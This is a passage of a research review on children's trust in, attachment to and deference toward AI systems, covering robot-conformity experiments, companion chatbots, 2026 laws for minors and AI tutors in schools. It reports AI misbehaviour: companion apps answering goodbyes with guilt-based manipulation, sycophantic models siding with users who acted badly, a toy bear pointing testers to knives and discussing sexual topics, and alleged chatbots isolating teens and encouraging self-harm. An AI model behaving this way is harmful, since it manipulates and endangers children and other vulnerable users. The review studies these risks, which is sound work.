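*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) studied behaviour somewhere between belief and obedience, using a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch introduced in 1951. Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working with him and gave the same wrong answer in two thirds of the rounds. In those rounds, his participants went along with the group 32% of the time.

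Vollmer and colleagues replaced the human group with three Nao robots. Of 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with the robots. Adults made more mistakes when the humans gave wrong answers, but the robots had no detectable effect. With only 20 people in each condition, though, Vollmer and colleagues could easily have missed a small one. Adults also resisted the robots in an earlier experiment with four Naos.

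They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse than those alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. There were two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time.

The experiment by Vollmer and colleagues is good evidence that the robots influenced the children, but it doesn't show that children yield to robots more than to people, because no children did the task with human accomplices. The children might also have been deferring to the adult who ran the session, introduced it as an "eye test" and treated the robots as fellow participants. The researchers accept this possibility, but reply that real robots will usually belong to someone too, and may pass on the social pressure of the people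 or organisations behind them. A school that gives every pupil an AI tutor might lend it authority in much the same way.

The study also did not test obedience, since the robots gave no instructions, and it may not have tested belief. People who write their answers privately in Asch's experiment tend to resist the group, which suggests that many of those who conform aloud know they are wrong. Public conformity still matters to the hypothesis, because a society could go along with AI control even if many people privately doubted that the systems were right.

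Asch also found that conformity drops sharply if even one other person breaks with the group. This is reassuring, because most children have a parent, teacher or friend who will sometimes contradict a chatbot. But several machines can easily give the same answer. A girl might check her homework app's answer with a smart speaker and then with a chatbot on her phone, without knowing that all three run on the same model.

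A test of practical authority would compare how children respond when a machine or a person tells them to do something they would rather not do, such as stop playing a game. Researchers have done far more studies on whether children believe machines than on whether they obey them, so there is much less evidence about obedience than the number of experiments on trust might suggest.

### How children judge chatbots

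In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each source a clear track record. Children who use a chatbot have to work out its record for themselves, and some do this by testing it. In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), 63 pupils at an American school used a chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and sneakers. Some were about seven, and the rest were 12 to 14. They generally trusted its answers, but one seventh-grader started with questions she could already answer, such as how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly. When the chatbot got them right, she decided she could rely on it.

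This method is sensible but has an obvious flaw, because children can only test a chatbot on things they already know, and these are often the things it is most likely to get right. A correct answer about T. rex is very weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about the dose of a medicine. The sessions lasted three to ten minutes, with university students on hand to help. They took place in spring 2023 with an old OpenAI model, so the evidence is older than the paper's 2025 date suggests.

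In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Pupils wrote a purpose and a set of rules, and set several traits on a scale from 1 to 3. Confidence controlled how certain the answers sounded, and transparency controlled how openly the chatbot explained its reasoning and limits. Without telling the pupils, the researchers also made the software give fluent but wrong answers when a pupil's instructions were vague or inconsistent, so that everyone would encounter errors.

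| Age of pupils | Chatbots | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The younger pupils wanted their chatbots to sound more confident, while the oldest valued explanation more. One high school pupil noticed that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness kept defending a wrong statement, but accepted a correction when both settings were in the middle. Younger children sometimes meant something different by trust. A teacher recalled an elementary pupil who couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic.

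Pupils aged 10 to 13 built 34 chatbots for hobbies and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built one of these ten and another chatbot for science, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. This isn't necessarily naive, since an adult might call a trick coin reliable for always landing on heads. Another pupil, who plainly understood that sounding certain is different from being right, gave his deliberately wrong chatbot high confidence but set his academic one to medium so that it could be corrected.

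The transcripts provide better evidence that pupils trusted the chatbots more than their quality warranted. Ozturk and colleagues used an AI model to score how well each chatbot followed its maker's design, after checking the method against human ratings. The hobby chatbots from the 10-to-13 group did worst, averaging 2.56 out of 4. So some of these pupils praised their chatbots for doing what they were meant to do, even though the group's chatbots did it rather badly on average.

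After the workshops, middle and high school pupils reported knowing more about AI errors, but some still designed chatbots that sounded highly confident. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that telling children AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check what it says.

The age differences are only suggestive. The youngest group made talking toys at a three-week summer programme, the middle group attended a two-day camp, and the oldest group, just 15 pupils, met online over six weeks. Any of these other differences could have affected the settings. The study recorded how pupils designed chatbots and what they said about them, but it did not test whether they would rely on a chatbot's answer when it mattered.

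### Whether trust fades with age or grows with better machines

If children simply grow out of trusting machines too much, the second link in the hypothesis fails. Some evidence suggests they do. Children give more weight to knowledge after the age of three, and six- and seven-year-olds drop an inaccurate partner faster than adults do. Children of seven to nine conformed to robots that adults resisted. But nobody in that experiment was between 9 and 18, so it can't show when the change happens or whether it is gradual.

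Other evidence suggests that trust in machines changes with age but does not disappear. Ozturk and colleagues cite a review by Hoehl and others, which found that older children are less likely to treat machines as human but more likely to trust their information. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) cites research in which older children increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts and people for personal information. This fits the American surveys, in which older teenagers were more likely to ask a chatbot questions even though they trusted AI companions less.

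Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found a similar division among young adults. They gave 55 Colombian undergraduates, averaging 19 years old, 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to for guidance. Overall, the students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI system such as ChatGPT 28% of the time. They preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI, which suggests that trust in AI could grow because human institutions disappoint people, even if AI doesn't improve. This last finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample was small and drawn from two university programmes, and the study used many statistical models.

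The more serious possibility is that children keep judging machines sensibly while the machines improve. A child who believes accurate sources should believe a 2026 chatbot more often than a 2023 one, and she would often be right to. Trust could also rise without generational replacement, because adults use the improved systems too. A rise at every age at once would be a period effect.

Better machines also make it harder for children to learn when to doubt them, because mistakes become rare and children have to find them without help. If a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong and a child checks one answer in ten, she would catch a mistake about once in every 500 answers, or once every 100 days at five questions a day. Most of the children in Flanagan and colleagues' game still followed their partner after one mistake, even though they had heard only four correct answers before it.

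Checking an AI's answers would only establish trust in it about matters of fact. A teenager who has checked a chatbot's chemistry answers for years and found them correct may reasonably believe the next one, but she has not learned whether the chatbot should decide which pupils may study chemistry.

Like the surveys, these experiments compare different ages at one time, so they can't show whether children now trust machines more than children of the same age used to. Li and Yow's experiment would be worth repeating because they collected their data years before ChatGPT came out. The younger children in their study were more willing to forgive an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot. If children of the same age now forgave both equally, and adults' trust in robots had not risen over the same years, that would be evidence of a cohort effect.

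## How companion chatbots create attachment, and what limits exist for minors

Psychologists define attachment as a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort and is upset to lose. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises attachment theory, which holds that people form such bonds with partners they perceive as safe and reliable. A chatbot can seem safe and reliable without being especially accurate, so children's caution about wrong answers may do little to stop them from becoming fond of one.

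The generational hypothesis holds only if this fondness turns into deference. There is fairly good evidence, much of it from adults, that chatbots can create attachment, but hardly any that attachment makes children follow a chatbot's decisions.

### Why a chatbot is easy to become attached to

Companion chatbots are always available, so a 14-year-old who has quarrelled with her best friend can open an app at 2 a.m., when everyone else she might tell is asleep. Amanda Lenhart of the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026), calls the attraction "frictionlessness", meaning that young people can talk about hard things without being judged.

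Many companion apps store what users tell them. If an app asks a girl the next day how a quarrel ended, she may feel that the two of them have a history. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) points out that a forgotten detail or an outage can then feel like damage to a relationship rather than a technical fault.

Users can also choose whom they talk to. Character.AI offers fictional characters, mentors, therapists and romantic partners, many made by other users. But in some of the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, users complain that characters drifted into romantic or sexual roles the users hadn't wanted.

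A chatbot never has a bad day or needs help from its user. Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, worries about small children whose AI companions "never say no, never misunderstand and never leave", because children learn to be friends partly by falling out and making up. Psychologist Thao Ha has a similar concern about teenagers in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

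Some companion apps simulate needs when a user tries to leave, so the user can feel needed without having to do anything for anybody. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major apps, five of which answered goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These messages increased engagement in a general-population sample.

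Chatbots also agree with their users a great deal, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had decided in every case that they had. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), someone had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. The models tested were of the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may flatter more or less.

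*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested warm chatbot language on young adolescents. 284 parents and their children aged 11 to 15 saw two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot claimed to care and promised always to listen. The other gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one and the rest liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53% also chose the warm one.

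On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the warm chatbot at 3.62 for emotional closeness and the plain one at 2.83. The gap in trust was smaller, 3.95 against 3.64, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among the differences that held up in their further checks. They found no clear difference in how helpful the two seemed. Warm wording made the chatbot feel closer without clearly increasing trust, at least among adolescents who had only read a conversation.

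### How a chatbot differs from a television character

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with someone who doesn't know you exist, such as a child's bond with a cartoon character. Even if the child says hello, the character does the same thing for every viewer, whereas a chatbot responds to what the child types.

Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" is the right word for attachment to a chatbot. Some defend the term, arguing that the relationship is one-sided because the chatbot has no experiences or purposes of its own. Others consider it too narrow for a system that can respond, draw on earlier conversations and change the direction of a new one. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the feeling of a two-way relationship to the chatbot's replies, its continuity between conversations and its recognisable personality. A television character also has a personality, but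 it can't reply and has no shared history with an individual child.

Teenagers can be hurt by a chatbot even when they know it isn't a person. Namvarpour and colleagues used an AI model to find Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written, and analysed quotations from 3,930 of them. Some users described guilt, obligation or grief over a chatbot they knew to be artificial. The posts can't show how common this is, because the search favoured accounts of attachment and distress, and nobody verified the writers' ages. But they suggest that reminding children they are talking to a machine won't reliably prevent attachment.

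### From confiding to following

The girl who quarrelled with her friend might tell a chatbot about it, ask it what to do and send the message it suggests. After a few months of this, she might let it decide which friends to keep. Evidence that children take the earlier steps is only weak evidence that they take the last one.

The best evidence on how confiding develops comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made the chatbot a bigger part of daily life at the start confided in it more at the end, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had confided before. Early confiding didn't predict heavier use later. Confiding may therefore grow out of habit more than the reverse. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the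 number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Half of the children in Common Sense Media's AI census had consulted AI about decisions on their future, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). But very few would ask a chatbot first, so it is probably a second opinion for most of them.

Flattery can make people more likely to turn to a chatbot for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US census. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. When participants could choose between response styles, most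 chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. People will apparently seek advice from a chatbot even when they don't consider its judgment especially good.

Cheng and colleagues tested how chatbot advice that takes the user's side affects people's judgement, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans whose average age was 38. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. Those with the supportive chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot slightly more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported.

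In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought better of the supposed human, but the reply changed their judgement just as much when they believed an AI had written it.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from critical chatbots persuading people they had been wrong. That would be more relevant to authority, since an unwelcome verdict is harder to accept than a compliment. A flattering chatbot mostly encourages people to do what they were already inclined to, so its users never find out whether they would obey it if they disagreed with it.

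The evidence for the last step comes mainly from lawsuits. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* describes claims that chatbots isolated teenagers from their families and encouraged some to end their lives. These allegations concern young people in crisis. If true, they show that a companion's influence can be terrible in individual cases, but not how an ordinary attached teenager would respond to an instruction she disagreed with. None of the experiments above tested that or measured whether people thought the chatbot had a right to decide.

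### Loneliness as cause and effect

Young people who go to AI for comfort tend to be unhappier than those who don't. In a school survey described in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 57.7% of students who sought emotional support from AI met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. The Jed Foundation found a similar pattern. Its lead researcher told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use harms students or whether distressed students seek out AI.

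Kim and colleagues' results support the second explanation. Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. The chatbot in the experiment can't have caused these differences, because the adolescents had only just read its words. The pattern also remained when the researchers accounted for earlier use of companion apps.

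Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that chatbots may also do some harm. In October 2026, Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that in her team's then-unpublished study of middle school pupils in one state, those who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. Maheux thinks the influence runs both ways. In her view, unhappy children turn to AI, which soothes them for the moment, but they then miss the chance to learn to cope with ordinary stress.

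This finding is the most relevant to the hypothesis because the participants were children, but NPR didn't report how many pupils took part or how large the effect was. Following pupils over time also doesn't rule out other causes. A boy whose best friend moves away may start using a chatbot and then grow lonelier because he misses his friend, and he might have been even lonelier without the chatbot.

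Zhang and colleagues found that adults who kept up heavy social use of chatbots had lower well-being a year later, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. We would expect this pattern if chatbots displace friends. But the researchers measured time with people only once, in the same survey as later chatbot use, so they can't tell which came first. The estimated effects were also tiny, around two or three hundredths of a standard deviation, and 63% of the original participants didn't return.

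*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports that students who felt supported by AI were less lonely in a later survey, but they also became more anxious about social contact, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

Random assignment is a better way to isolate a cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks, varying whether they typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal. It found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness or emotional dependence. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether using one is worse than using none. The review that describes the manipulative goodbyes also cites a study whose four-week follow-up found word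 games more habit-forming than an AI companion. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants became less satisfied with their real social lives after three weeks of sycophantic AI.

A small harmful effect from heavy use of companion chatbots seems plausible, but nobody has established its size in children. Even a small effect would matter to the hypothesis, because a teenager who sees fewer people is less likely to hear someone contradict her chatbot.

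### Toys that talk

Toy makers now put chatbots into teddy bears and small robots, so children can have an AI companion before they can read. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several of these toys for its *Trouble in Toyland 2025* report. FoloToy's Kumma, a bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models.

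The report also found that some of the toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave, which matters more for attachment than the failures that got the attention. A teenager may recognise this as a trick to keep her talking, but a four-year-old may think she has hurt her bear's feelings. The testers were adults, so the report doesn't show how children respond to the toys.

Grindal expects small children to bond with such products more readily as the technology improves. Preschoolers already attribute feelings and intentions to things with eyes and ears. Most can still tell AI from a person, but he thinks this is because current systems pause too long or sound too much like an adult reading a script, and engineers can fix both. This is a prediction, but it fits the earlier finding that young children often preferred a robot to a human as a friend. A toy also has a parent's implied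 approval, unlike an app a teenager uses in secret, because a parent has usually bought it.

### What teenagers gain, and the warning against moral panic

Teenagers use companions to complain about a bad day, try out an identity or rehearse a conversation they are dreading. Lenhart says chatbots stand in for therapy for some who can't get it, though she adds that young people often can't judge whether the health information is accurate. Lonely people may benefit most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive association between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. (This was an association too, so it deserves the same caution as the discouraging ones.)

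Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, speaking on the same panel as Lenhart, warned against "moral panic" and argued that past debates about media had often overstated the harm. The surveys partly support him, since most teenagers still find talking to friends more satisfying than talking to AI companions. Even the warm chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment sensibly encouraged the pupil to speak to the group again. A companion that regularly encourages children to go back to their friends could lead them to spend more time with other people.

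But benefits don't count against the hypothesis, because a companion that helps a lonely boy through a bad year gives him a good reason to stay attached to it, and perhaps to take its advice about other things.

### The limits in December 2026

Most restrictions on companions for minors date from the past 14 months.

| Rule | Status | Main limits for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's own policy | Since November 2025 | No open-ended chat with characters |
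| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosures, self-harm protocols and extra safeguards for known minors |
| Australia's online safety codes | Cover companion chatbots since March 2026 | Age checks, and no sexual or self-harm content |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | A draft required a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed 10 September 2026 | Limits on time, memory and notifications |
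| New York S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | No flattery, claimed relationships or use of old personal details |
| US GUARD Act | Cleared a Senate committee in April 2026, not yet law | No companion chatbots at all |

Character.AI's policy restricts minors' access to companion chatbots, and the GUARD Act would do so by law. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill 22–0 after narrowing its age checks to companion chatbots and dropping a reminder every 30 minutes that the user is talking to a machine. Several senators who voted for it still wanted changes, and Ted Cruz has a competing bill based on parent-managed family accounts. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four further proposals from a Senate committee, covering addictive design and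 chatbots, that conflict with a package the House has already passed.

The GUARD Act would define a companion by what its maker designed it to do. A teenager who lost access to a virtual boyfriend could still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such chatbots can turn into companions through repeated use. A ban based on the maker's intent might therefore move some attachments to other products instead of preventing them.

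Australia's codes restrict subjects, so a companion that avoided sex and self-harm could still be as affectionate as its maker liked.

California's SB 243 also did little to limit attachment itself. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) explains that the law excludes voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user. A talking bear that remembers a child's birthday would presumably not qualify for that exclusion. SB 1119, which replaces the rules for minors, goes further. According to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), companies must turn off push notifications and lasting memory by default, with some exceptions to the memory rule from age 16. They must also limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

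These defaults restrict memory and constant availability, two of the features that create attachment. But parents can change them, and only the heaviest users would reach the two-hour daily limit. Young Americans spend about an hour with AI of all kinds on the days they use it.

New York's law comes closest to regulating the emotional bond itself. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot may not present itself to minors as human or capable of emotion, claim to have a relationship with them, make emotional appeals or flatter them. It also may not use information about their health or personal life that they shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

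Enforcement could be difficult. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) explains that only the state attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) notes that the law leaves "flattery" and "sycophancy" undefined. A chatbot that congratulates a pupil on solving an equation might be flattering her or just giving feedback. In Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, also objects to the vague wording and fears that children will lose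 tools that help them learn.

### Whether the limits reduce attachment

It is too early to know whether any of these rules make children less attached, but the experiments offer some guidance. Reminders that a chatbot is artificial seem weak, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were just as swayed by advice they believed came from an AI, and the Reddit users grieved for chatbots they knew to be artificial. Changing how a chatbot talks throughout a conversation looks more promising, because adolescents felt clearly less close to Kim and colleagues' plain chatbot than to the warm one. Senators therefore probably weakened the GUARD Act very little when they removed the half-hourly reminder. New York's restrictions on style are more likely to work, if the state can enforce them.

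Even a successful law of this kind might reduce children's attachment to chatbots more than it reduces the chatbots' authority. The adolescents found the plain chatbot about as helpful as the warm one. New York also bars chatbots from taking on the role of an authority figure, but children tend to believe sources that are usually right, even if those sources don't claim any authority. A girl in New York might stop thinking of her chatbot as a friend but still consult it about everything. The restrictions end when she turns 18, and the same company can then offer her a chatbot that flatters her, remembers her and claims to be her friend.

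## How schools give AI tutors authority

A child can delete a companion app she dislikes, but her school can require her to use a chatbot. A teacher she trusts may tell her to use it, and the software may also set her exercises or mark her work. More than half of American teenagers already use chatbots for schoolwork.

School is where a child is most likely to meet an AI system with practical authority, meaning the standing to be obeyed. But so far governments have mostly brought in chatbots that answer questions, and pupils ignore them much of the time. There is hardly any evidence on how software that makes decisions about pupils affects their attitudes.

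### Helper, tutor and judge

In Евроком's *Естония въвежда изкуствен интелект в училище* (2026), a pupil in Tallinn described a typical use of AI as a helper. When she can't solve a maths problem, she asks ChatGPT to explain it, and if the explanation is too hard, she asks for a simpler one. She may well believe what it tells her, but she decides when to ask and what to do with the answer.

A tutor has more power when it decides what a pupil works on next. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial maths sessions in Tennessee in which practice software imported each pupil's latest test scores and used them to choose exercises and videos. Teachers could review and change these choices, but otherwise the pupil worked on what the software had picked.

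An AI system judges pupils when it grades their work or flags them for misconduct. Suppose a detector labels a boy's history essay as machine-written. He knows the label is wrong, but his school makes him spend the weekend writing another essay.

Only the judge and the tutor that sets the work exercise practical authority, and a product can move from one role to another. The sessions in Tennessee also included Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. At first, pupils could click an icon to get its help. In January 2026, Khan Academy made it open by default, and a later redesign activates it throughout practice, because pupils weren't seeking its help on their own.

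### What the national programmes reach

Estonia's AI Leap is one of the earliest national programmes to put chatbots into ordinary lessons. In *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, Shah (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that nearly 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades have free access to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that guide them with questions. However, about half of the country's 20,000 upper-secondary pupils were using the platform in May 2026, according to tportal's *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja*.

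Teachers still shape most of what happens in class. In one English class, pupils role-played with ChatGPT as guests at the 1816 gathering where Mary Shelley conceived *Frankenstein*. At the Tallinn school that Evrokom visited, an educational technologist said teachers used AI more for planning lessons than for teaching. Some pupils try to bypass the restrictions and get direct answers. A smaller group refuses to use AI at all, which suggests that official endorsement doesn't persuade everyone.

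Kristina Kallas, the education minister, thinks children should first learn to read, count and get on with other people, so AI Leap starts at about 16. But Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that vocational schools are joining and that schools for younger pupils are eager to follow. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, says younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

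AI Leap publishes a summary of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The analysis examined the software, school culture, human relationships and the role of technology companies. Greece and Slovakia have made their own agreements with OpenAI.

In December 2025, El Salvador's government agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to provide the chatbot Grok as a tutor in more than 5,000 public schools over two years. Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that the program is intended to reach more than a million pupils and that teachers will stay in charge of lessons.

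A smaller number of schools have any digital tutor: about 1,000, up from ten in 2024, according to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*. The programme therefore began before the Grok agreement, and the figure doesn't show that Grok has reached 1,000 schools. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) describes a reform backed by the World Bank that includes tracking pupils' learning in real time and aims to benefit about 500,000 pupils.

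The government says that pupils with virtual assistants in 171 pilot schools scored above the national average in reading, maths and science. But San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola* reports that teacher attendance rose from 76% to 97% during the pilot, and Graterol, in *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*, lists teacher training and new teaching methods among the changes. Pupils probably learn more when their teachers attend more often, so nobody can tell from these results what the AI contributed.

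China's compulsory AI education consists mainly of lessons about AI rather than lessons taught by it. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI education a year. National guidance from the same year bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own. A child could complete such a course without taking instructions from an AI system, although the course might still teach her to admire AI.

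In March 2025, South Korea introduced AI textbooks for maths, English and computing that adapted exercises to each pupil. Parents and teachers objected, and that August the National Assembly stripped the books of their status as official textbooks and made them optional supplementary material. The reversal shows that a state can still undo such a policy, at least while parents and teachers remember lessons without AI and have paper textbooks to return to.

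### What pupils learn, and what they lose when the tutor goes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of AI tutoring, which took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. The researchers gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 and others a version designed to protect learning. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

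During practice, performance improved by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the protective one, according to the abstract of an early version of the paper, quoted in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the protective one avoided this loss, but they learned no more than pupils who had practised with a textbook and notes.

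KQED reports that pupils often just asked the chatbot for the answer, although it solved the maths problems correctly only half the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would remove one source of harm but give pupils even less reason to work anything out themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the pupils also overestimated how much they had learned. Pupils who don't notice that they are learning less have no reason to rely less on AI.

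*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a newer working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, adds to the worry. One of its researchers told FutureEd that "cognitive surrender" might extend beyond maths word problems to writing and science.

The Tennessee trial better reflects ordinary schooling because it lasted two school years and covered 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole grades either to Khan Academy with Khanmigo or to the usual remedial lessons, which often included other software. The AI group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in maths, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A full year of active participation raised scores by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations.

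These gains are modest but real, and they cost only about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of roughly 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. However, the gains in Tennessee were about what Khan Academy practice would be expected to produce without Khanmigo.

One reason may be that pupils hardly talked to it. Almost all tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In another study, described by LA School Report, pupils averaged two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected an hour.

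These figures count against a simple version of the generational hypothesis, in which schools give children AI to use and the children come to depend on it. In Tennessee, pupils had to attend the sessions but didn't have to talk to the tutor, and most didn't. The placement software, which nobody needed to talk to, had more influence than the chatbot on what pupils did each day.

Other designs have done better. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in Ghana in which two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp produced gains of about 0.36 standard deviations. In another, Harvard undergraduates learned roughly twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class. In five British schools, a human expert vetted messages drafted by an AI model before pupils saw them, and the pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. (They believed they were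 talking to a person, so their trust may not carry over to an AI tutor that they know is one.)

The most promising recent results come from tutors that offer help without being asked. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested 400 American adults who could not set up a simple equation about fencing. After each practice attempt, some saw only the correct answer, some got a general explanation, and some also got an AI's explanation of their own error. The rest talked with a tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions.

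People whose tutor asked them questions corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations on test questions like those they had practised. They also found the session less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit for learning, which makes the result more convincing. However, the participants averaged about 40 years old and took the test in the same session. In a separate experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built AI into a system that required pupils to master each exercise, and found marginally significant gains on a delayed test (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026).

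If these results hold up in classrooms, schools that follow good teaching practice will move towards tutors with more practical authority. A chatbot that waits for questions leaves pupils in control, but they mostly don't ask any. They may learn more from a tutor that steps in after every mistake, which takes away some of that control. Using such a tutor could get children used to software deciding what they do next, even if the school had excellent reasons for adopting it.

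### How often learners accept a tutor's mistakes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Pupils adopted the wrong answers 52.1% of the time, and all but two accepted at least one.

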